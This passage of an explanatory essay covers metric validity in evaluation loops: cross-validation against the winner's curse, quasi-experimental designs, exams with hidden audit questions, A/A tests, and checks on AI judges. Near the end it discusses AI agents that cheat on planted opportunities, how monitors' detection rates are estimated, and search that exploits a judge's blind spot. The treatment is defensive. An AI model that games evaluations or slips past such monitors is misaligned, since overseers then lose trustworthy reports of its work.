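The uncorrected method can pick the wrong metric as well as exaggerate the gains. Suppose the notification service is deciding whether to base launches on visits or replies read. For visits, the covariance with effects on retention is 1 for the true effects and 4 for the chance errors. For replies read, the figures are 3 and 1. If the two metrics' measured effects are equally variable, the uncorrected method scores visits 5 and replies read 4, so it picks visits, although launching on replies read would improve retention three times as much. Cross-validation removes the chance part because the data used to make the decision and the data used to measure the result come from different people.

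Netflix's existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in an older short-term metric. One alternative did the same with a new metric. Another launched the version with the largest gain in the new metric, as long as its gain in either metric was significant. Before correction, the either-metric rule looked far better than the new-metric rule, but cross-validation showed them to be about equal. Both beat the existing rule. Chou and colleagues estimate that the either-metric rule, which Netflix adopted, would have increased the total gain by 33%.

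The evidence for that 33% is moderate. If the rules were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 to 9% of the time. Chou and colleagues also tried several combinations that they don't report, so the figure may itself be slightly inflated by the winner's curse. But cross-validation slightly underestimates each rule's performance, because it gives the rule less data than it would normally have. The method also assumes that launching one change doesn't alter the effects of the others.

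### When the service can't randomise individuals

A service can't always give a change to some users and withhold it from others. It may be reorganising a conversation that friends share, or responding to a law in one country. It then has to compare whole places or periods instead of individual users.

| Design | What it compares | Assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Places that have the change and places still waiting | The order of release is unrelated to how the places would otherwise have fared | Compare early and late places before any had the change |
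| Switchback | Periods with the change and periods without it | The effect ends when the period ends | Compare "off" periods that follow "on" periods with those that follow "off" periods |
| Difference-in-differences | The rise in one place and the rise in another | Both would have risen equally without the change | Compare their trends over several earlier periods |
| Synthetic control | One place and a weighted mix of others | A mix that matched the past would have gone on matching | Repeat the calculation for places that never got the change |

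A staged rollout is the easiest method to get right, because a company that plans to release a change gradually can randomize the order, though many don't. *More Bang for Their Bucks*, on new features for online advertisers, describes trials in which customer service staff chose whom to invite and the advertisers decided whether to take part. Advertisers who accept may have been about to grow anyway. Measuring a 180-day outcome also requires the last places to wait at least 180 days for the change, which few release schedules allow.

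In a switchback, the whole service alternates between versions. Suppose a daily coin toss determines whether the service uses a new rule, which adds 0.3 visits per user that day and another 0.1 the day after. The later visits fall equally on "on" and "off" days, so the comparison shows a gain of 0.3, while a permanent launch would add 0.4. Comparing "off" days that follow "on" days with other "off" days reveals the problem, because the first group has 0.1 more visits per user. Longer periods would reduce the error, but no switchback can measure a version's effect on satisfaction after 180 days, since every user experiences both versions.

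Suppose the service releases a rule only in Denmark and uses difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. Visits rise from 3.0 to 3.4 in Denmark and from 2.8 to 3.0 in Norway, so the estimated effect is 0.4 minus 0.2, or 0.2 visits. If Denmark had already been gaining 0.1 more than Norway in each earlier period, half of that effect would probably have occurred without the rule. Similar past trends support the assumption that visits in both countries would have risen equally without the rule, but they don't prove it, because something else may have happened in Denmark when the rule was released. Regression to the mean can also inflate the estimate. If the owners chose Denmark because it was having a bad month, it would probably have recovered faster than Norway even without the rule.

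When no single country is a good match, the owners can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of several countries. For example, 60% of Norway's figure plus 40% of Sweden's might closely match Denmark's visits for the two years before the release. The same mix then estimates what Denmark's visits would have been afterward without the rule. To judge the gap between that estimate and Denmark's actual visits, the owners can calculate the same kind of gap for 19 countries that never got the rule. If three of them have gaps at least as large as Denmark's, then four of the 20 countries do, counting Denmark, and the result is weak. The strongest possible result with 20 countries is one in 20, regardless of how many people live in them.

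### When the change keeps changing

So far each change has stayed the same while the owners measured it. In many long experiments, engineers keep improving the new version, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that a model can also change without them as it learns from new data. The outcome at time *t* then depends on everything the person has received,

*Y*ₜ(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ),

where *Z*₁ is the version in the first period, *Z*₂ the version in the second, and so on. A randomised comparison can measure the difference between two such sequences.

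Suppose the notification service freezes its rule for one random group and updates it 26 times for everyone else. After 180 days, 60% of the frozen group and 63% of the others are satisfied users. The owners can attribute the 3-point difference to the sequence of updates, but they can't conclude that the final rule would produce the same gain for someone who started with it, because the people they measured had also experienced the 25 earlier updates. Sigerson and colleagues list the long-term effect of the final version, the effects of individual refinements, and the interactions between them as open problems.

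There may not be a unique way to divide the credit even if the owners know every effect. In the earlier example, A and B each added 2 points alone, but together they added 3. Whichever came first gets 2 points and the other gets 1, so the split depends on the order. Giving each 1.5 is a fair way to share a bonus, but it doesn't measure what either change did.

The value of a revision is easier to estimate. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) considers a feature that engineers test on some users, improve, and test again. If the first version added 0.1 visits and the second added 0.3, the revision seems to be worth 0.2. This assumes that the first version's effect would have been the same in the second test. If that test ran during a holiday, when any extra alert gets more visits, the revision may be worth less than that. Keeping a few users on the first version during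 the second test would show how much the revision added.

In an automated loop, later changes also depend on earlier results. If A had failed, the program might never have proposed B. The comparison with a frozen group therefore measures the effect of running the loop, including its choices about what to try next, which the owners need to know when deciding whether to keep running it. To measure the effect of a single update, they have to withhold it from a random group of users when it comes out, while still giving that group the later updates. This is possible only while the later updates work without it.

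## How a loop checks and corrects its own measurements

A thermostat turns up the heating when its thermometer shows that the room is cold. If the thermometer reads three degrees too low, the thermostat will keep the room too warm, because it has no second reading to check the thermometer against. Most evaluation loops have the same weakness. When the notification service's visits fall, its engineers try new rules until visits recover, but nothing in that process tests whether visits are still worth counting.

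### Three abilities

A self-correcting loop can do three things:

1. Notice that a measurement has gone wrong.
2. Find out why.
3. Change the measurement or the system by rules that the owners set beforehand.

Suppose the service's alerts stop showing the sender's name, and visits rise while satisfaction in its survey falls. The engineers restore the name in a random sample of alerts, and the extra visits disappear from that sample, which shows that hiding the name caused them. A rule the engineers wrote months earlier then requires them to stop new launches, return to the last version that passed, and exclude visits prompted by nameless alerts from the metric. A loop that only tunes for visits would have kept hiding the names because doing so raised visits.

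People can do any of this work, so a self-correcting loop doesn't have to be fully automatic. But the rules have to be set before the results are in, because afterward a team that likes its new rule can nearly always find a reason to distrust the survey.

Owners can also set a rule so loose that almost any result passes. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes a panel that considered how to use NAEP, a national test, to check states' own results. The panel concluded that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. By that standard, a national gain of 0.01 standard deviations would confirm a state gain of 0.40. A more useful rule would set a minimum, such as a national gain at least half the state's, and specify what happens if the gain falls short.

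### Audit questions inside the exam

An external test like NAEP covers only some grades and years, and pupils may not try hard on it. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which are high-stakes exams that include audit questions. The audit questions cover what the exam is supposed to measure but avoid the patterns that teachers can prepare pupils for. If pupils improve on the ordinary questions but not on the audit questions, the scores are probably inflated.

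Some patterns concern which topics come up. Let ζ be the exam score and πᵢ a pupil's performance on topic *i*. The topic's *test weight* is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

the amount by which the score changes when performance on that topic changes. Its *inference weight* is how much the topic matters to the people who use the score. Suppose an exam gives algebra and geometry a weight of 0.5 each and leaves out statistics, while the proper weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Teachers move lessons from statistics to the other two, so pupils gain 10 points in algebra and geometry and lose 10 in statistics. The score rises by 10 points, but the pupils' overall mastery rises by only 4. They really did improve at algebra and geometry, so a closer look at those questions would find nothing wrong.

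Real exams can weight skills very unevenly. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, reports that over five years, about 12% of the points on New York's eighth-grade English tests were for interpreting characters, plot and similar features, and about 2% were for judging whether information in a text was valid and accurate.

Other patterns concern how questions look. Exam writers like right-angled triangles whose sides are whole numbers, and one test-preparation book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises them can answer the usual question without understanding Pythagoras' theorem. A suitable audit question would allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Massachusetts tests generally asked for the volume of a full box, so an audit question could ask about one that was partly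 full.

### Why the starting point matters

Exam boards need to know whether this year's pupils did better or merely had easier questions. They usually repeat a few *linking questions* from the year before. In the model that Koretz and Béguin use, a pupil with proficiency θ answers a question correctly with probability

γ + (1 − γ) × e^(α(θ − β))/(1 + e^(α(θ − β))),

where β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply it separates stronger pupils from weaker ones, and γ is the chance of a correct guess.

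With α = 1 and no guessing, a typical pupil with a proficiency of 0 in the first year gets a linking question of difficulty 0 right half the time. The next year, typical pupils get it right 62% of the time, so the board concludes that proficiency has risen to 0.5. But if coaching lowered the question's difficulty to −0.4, proficiency rose only to 0.1, and the board has built the inflation into its scale.

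The usual safeguard is to look for linking questions whose difficulty changed more or less than that of the others. This fails if coaching has made them all easier, because none will stand out. Keeping the linking questions secret doesn't prevent this, because they resemble the rest of the exam, and practice on similar questions carries over.

An audit question used from the first year would expose the error. If its difficulty is 0.5, pupils get it right 38% of the time in the first year and 40% in the second, whereas a real rise in proficiency to 0.5 would have produced 50%. If the board first uses the question in the second year, however, it has only the 40% result. Believing that proficiency is 0.5, it will conclude that the question's difficulty is 0.9 and miss the inflation.

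This is the main difference between the five designs that Koretz and Béguin propose.

| When the audit questions enter | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One set, from the first year | Measures inflation since the start | Writers must guess which patterns teachers will use, and teachers may come to know the audit questions |
| Several sets, calibrated in the first year and then rotated | Harder to prepare for | Writers still have to guess |
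| After a few years | Writers can see what teachers are doing | Can't measure earlier inflation |
| One set at the start and another later | The first set links the second to the original scale | Takes up more of the exam, and fails if coaching has reached the first set |
| After a few years, calibrated on pupils elsewhere | Can measure earlier inflation | Needs schools with little to gain, whose pupils may not try |

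Late audit questions can still show where inflation is worse. Suppose pupils in the schools with the fastest-rising scores do 23 points better on ordinary questions than on audit questions, and pupils elsewhere do 15 points better. The 8-point difference suggests more inflation in the first group. It doesn't show the total inflation in either group, because nobody knows how large each group's gap would have been without coaching.

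Kentucky's exam reused some questions, which had already allowed a rough version of this comparison. Koretz and Béguin describe an earlier study that found no relationship in reading between a school's gains and how its pupils did on new questions relative to reused ones. In maths, pupils at schools with larger gains did modestly worse on the new questions in three of four comparisons. Correlations between Kentucky's exam and an outside test stayed stable despite severe score inflation, so an alarm based on correlation would not have detected it.

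### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation in New York State's maths exams for the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. They chose a state where they knew scores were inflated. Eighth-grade scores on the state exam had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores had in the four years spanning that period.

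| Trial | Audit questions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six in each version of a separate field test | Few pupils, with little reason to try |
| B | Up to four per pupil in the real exam | Very few questions |
| C | Questions on topics the state had just begun to test | The state's contractor chose them |

The exam had been running for years before any audit questions were introduced, so the researchers compared groups of pupils. They expected the most inflation among pupils who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before, since schools gain most by getting those pupils over it.

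The fourth-grade results supported this. In all seven versions of the test analysed, the gap between ordinary and audit questions was significantly larger for pupils just below the mark. In six of the seven, such a result would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Comparisons between whole schools were less consistent. Pupils from poorer families also had a larger gap in trial C, but the effect was about a third as large.

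Results in the other grades were less encouraging. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were hardly more difficult than the ordinary ones, which suggests that they weren't working as audits. In one grade in trial C, the state seems to have made the exam less predictable, leaving too little difference between the two kinds of question. A null result may therefore mean either that there is no inflation or that the audit questions are too familiar to reveal it.

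Koretz and colleagues argue that their design was strongly biased against finding inflation. A score based on four or six questions is mostly noise, and the gap between two such scores is even noisier. They also deliberately kept the audit questions similar to the ordinary ones, and any coaching that carried over to the audit questions would have narrowed the gap.

Another possible bias would overstate inflation. Very strong pupils get nearly everything right, so they have a small gap for reasons unrelated to coaching. In the model above, a pupil with a proficiency of 3 would correctly answer 95% of questions of difficulty 0 and 88% of questions of difficulty 1, a gap of 7 points. A pupil with a proficiency of 0.5 would have a gap of about 24 points. The researchers assume that these differences don't vary much between their groups. If they do, some of the fourth-grade result isn't inflation.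 Comparing pupils just below the mark with those just above it would be a stricter test, because their proficiency is nearly the same.

### Objections to self-monitoring exams

Koretz and Béguin think making the whole exam unpredictable is impractical because it would take too many new questions and make it hard to compare years. *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a comment on their proposal in the same journal, discusses cheating and computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. Adaptive tests can give different pupils different questions. This makes rehearsal harder only if the pool of questions is large and varied, because teachers could still find the same patterns in a large pool of near-copies.

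The economist Derek Neal proposed using one exam, with varied and unpredictable questions, to judge teachers and a separate, conventional exam to track pupils' progress. Koretz objects that this would roughly double testing time, and that pupils may not try on an exam that matters only to their teachers.

Koretz also calls his own proposal "largely untried". Nobody yet knows how different an audit question should be, and a short set of them may be too unreliable to judge a single school. I see no reason to dispute that based on the New York results.

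The notification service could build the same check into its alerts. From the start, it would show the sender's name in a random 2% of alerts, regardless of the current rule. Suppose people open 20% of both kinds at first, and a year later they open 30% of ordinary alerts but still 20% of those with names. All of the growth came from what engineers were free to change. Better timing or wording could explain some of it, so engineers would have to vary one feature at a time to find the cause.

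### Checks with a known answer

A loop can also test a measurement by using it where the right answer is already known. In an *A/A test*, two randomly assigned groups get the same version, so any difference between them is due to chance or a fault. About 5% of such tests should be significant at the 5% level. In 1,000 tests, about 36 to 64 significant results would be consistent with chance.

Suppose the service assigns users at random but calculates its margins of error as though every alert went to a different person. If each user gets 10 alerts and the responses of one user have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is

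1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

times the calculated one. About 240 of the 1,000 tests would then be significant, and the owners would know that their ordinary experiments produce far too many false findings. A single A/A test would probably miss this fault, since it would come out clean 76% of the time.

A/A tests can't detect when a metric has stopped tracking the outcome. A count of visits could pass every A/A test even if hidden names were driving people away.

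*Deliberate degradation* means making a service worse on purpose to test whether a metric detects the harm. For one week, the service might delay alerts about wanted replies by a few hours for a random group of users. If the engineers expect a fall of 0.05 visits per user, with a standard deviation of 2, they need about 25,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the metric doesn't change, it may be too insensitive to protect users. It is worse if the metric rises. For example, if a broken link sends people to the home page instead of the reply, some will come back twice to look for it, so the fault will increase visits.

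Degradation that deliberately harms users needs a good reason and should be mild, brief and easy to reverse. Testing an AI judge doesn't require harming users, because engineers can put errors into copies of good answers. If Gozel's judge had first rated a few programs with known faults in merging ranges, engineers might have found its blind spot before the search exploited it.

The opposite check changes form but not substance. Suppose engineers take 200 good answers and make two copies of each, one with a necessary fact removed and one with a paragraph of repetition added. The judge's average score falls by 0.2 points out of 10 for the first set and rises by 0.6 for the second. A sound judge wouldn't reward the repetition. With this one, padding can make up for three missing facts, so a search for high scores is likely to favor padded answers.

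The form of an exam question can affect its difficulty too. Koretz and Béguin cite an experiment with questions from an American graduate admissions test, in which people generally found close copies of a maths question easier than questions with the same mathematical content in a different style.

These checks are better at finding bad measurements than at confirming good ones, because each covers only a fault that somebody thought to test for.

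### Planted opportunities to cheat

Evaluators of AI agents can plant an opportunity to cheat, such as a way to get credit for a task without doing it. Because they know where it is, they can check directly whether an agent used it, without judging the agent's account of its work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026) tests agents this way.

Reviewers can also use planted cases to measure how well a monitor works. Suppose they secretly add 50 known cases of cheating to a batch of records, and the monitor flags 40 of them. Its detection rate is about 80%. If it also flags 24 genuine cases, the batch probably contains around 24/0.8, or 30, genuine cases in total. With only 50 planted cases, the detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total between 27 and 36. The estimate will be too low if genuine cheating is harder to spot than the planted kind, as it may well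 be.

Even rare cheating is a problem for a loop that runs many agents and keeps the best score. For three hypothetical agents that cheat at different rates, the last column shows how likely cheating is to occur at least once in 100 independent runs.

| Hypothetical agent | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 63% |
| C | 5% | 99% |

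If cheating produces the top score, a loop that uses agent B will pick a cheating run more than half the time, even though 99% of that agent's runs are honest. Owners should therefore inspect the winning run closely, even when the average cheating rate is low. An agent may also cheat at a different rate in ordinary work than in planted scenarios.

### Acting on a disagreement

In June 2026, an automated AI training loop detected that its internal metric was setting records while its results on the external target stayed the same, and it changed how it weighted its evidence.

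Suppose the notification service's index predicts that a rule will raise retention by 2 percentage points, but a direct measurement shows no change, with a standard error of 1 point. A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared error. If the engineers believe the index has a typical error of 0.5 points, the index gets a weight of 4, the direct measurement gets a weight of 1, and the combined estimate is a gain of 1.6 points. They then compare the index with completed experiments and find that its typical error is 3 points. Reweighting the index to 1/9 lowers the combined estimate to 0.2 points.

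The new weights should come from experiments other than the one under review. Otherwise, the loop could choose weights that favor its latest change.

The June case shows that an automated loop can notice such a disagreement and respond to it. It can't show how often loops miss one, because people are less likely to hear about the failures. Even without that bias, one success in one attempt is weak evidence, since a method that works only one time in 20 could still succeed on its first try. A change of weights also doesn't count as a successful correction until the external target improves.

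Changing a metric also creates a break in the records. If the service stops counting visits from nameless alerts, its average might drop from 3.3 to 3.1 overnight even though nobody's behavior changed. The engineers should calculate both versions for the same weeks, so that nobody mistakes a drop caused by the new definition for a real decline.

For these checks to work, neither the system nor the people tuning it should be able to alter the raw logs, random assignments, audit questions or thresholds for action. A separate program should calculate the results from those records, and any correction should be recorded beside the original entry instead of replacing it.

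### Who checks the checker?

There is an old objection to any scheme of this kind:

1. Owners may trust a measurement only if they have checked it with something they already trust.
2. Every check is itself a measurement.
3. So every check needs another check, and that one needs another.
4. Nobody can carry out an endless series of checks.
5. Therefore owners may not trust any measurement.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is the weakest, because trust comes in degrees and two imperfect checks can support each other even if neither was fully trusted beforehand. When a survey, a count of people who left and a set of interviews all indicate harm, the simplest explanation is usually that there is harm.

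This reply works only if the checks have different weaknesses. Suppose each check misses a fraction *p* of harmful changes, and a further fraction *c* of harmful changes gets past all of them because of a weakness they share. With *k* checks that are otherwise independent, the share that gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ᵏ.

| Number of checks, each with *p* = 20% | No shared weakness | Shared weakness, *c* = 5% |
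|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

If the checks share a weakness, going from three to five barely helps. Extra checks also reject more good changes. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, five independent checks will together reject 23% of them.

The claim that two checks have different weaknesses also needs checking, and owners can partly test it. If each check misses 20% of 200 changes known to be harmful, and their mistakes are independent, about 8 changes should get past both. If 30 get past both, the checks share a weakness. The test covers only the kinds of harm that owners already know about.

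Randomisation and late outcomes give the checks a firmer basis because neither depends on a judge's opinion. Random assignment makes two groups comparable through the way the service forms them. Whether someone still uses the service on day 180 is a fact, so the service can compare a predicted gain in retention with how many people actually stayed. Lost records or a faulty random number generator can undermine these checks, but people can look for those faults without relying on a wiser judge.

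So the regress has a practical answer, though some doubt remains at the end. The owners also can't settle by measurement whether satisfaction after 180 days is what they ought to want.

### When a check becomes a target

A check loses value once the system or its engineers start working to pass it. Suppose the notification service's loop proposes 20 harmful rules a week, all of which raise visits, and an audit catches 95% of them. One gets through each week, and the loop keeps it because visits went up. After 26 weeks, the service has adopted 26 harmful rules, all of which passed the audit. The loop then builds new candidates from these rules. The new candidates are likely to share whatever got the earlier ones past the audit, so the audit will catch a smaller share of harmful rules.

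Rotating the audit questions and reporting only whether a rule passed both slow this down. The engineers should also treat a failure as a reason to investigate. If they discard the failed rule and try the next one, they are selecting rules for their ability to pass.

Koretz and Béguin suggest that audit questions might also discourage narrow test preparation, because teachers who know about them can no longer count on the usual patterns.

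The larger obstacle may be that few people in an organisation want to know whether its gains are real. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in the American school system had an incentive to maximise score gains, and that audit questions could only leave those gains unchanged or reduce them. They concluded that self-monitoring would require a change in policy or a third party with no stake in the scores. A product team whose bonus depends on visits is in the same position, so the owners should give the audit to someone else.
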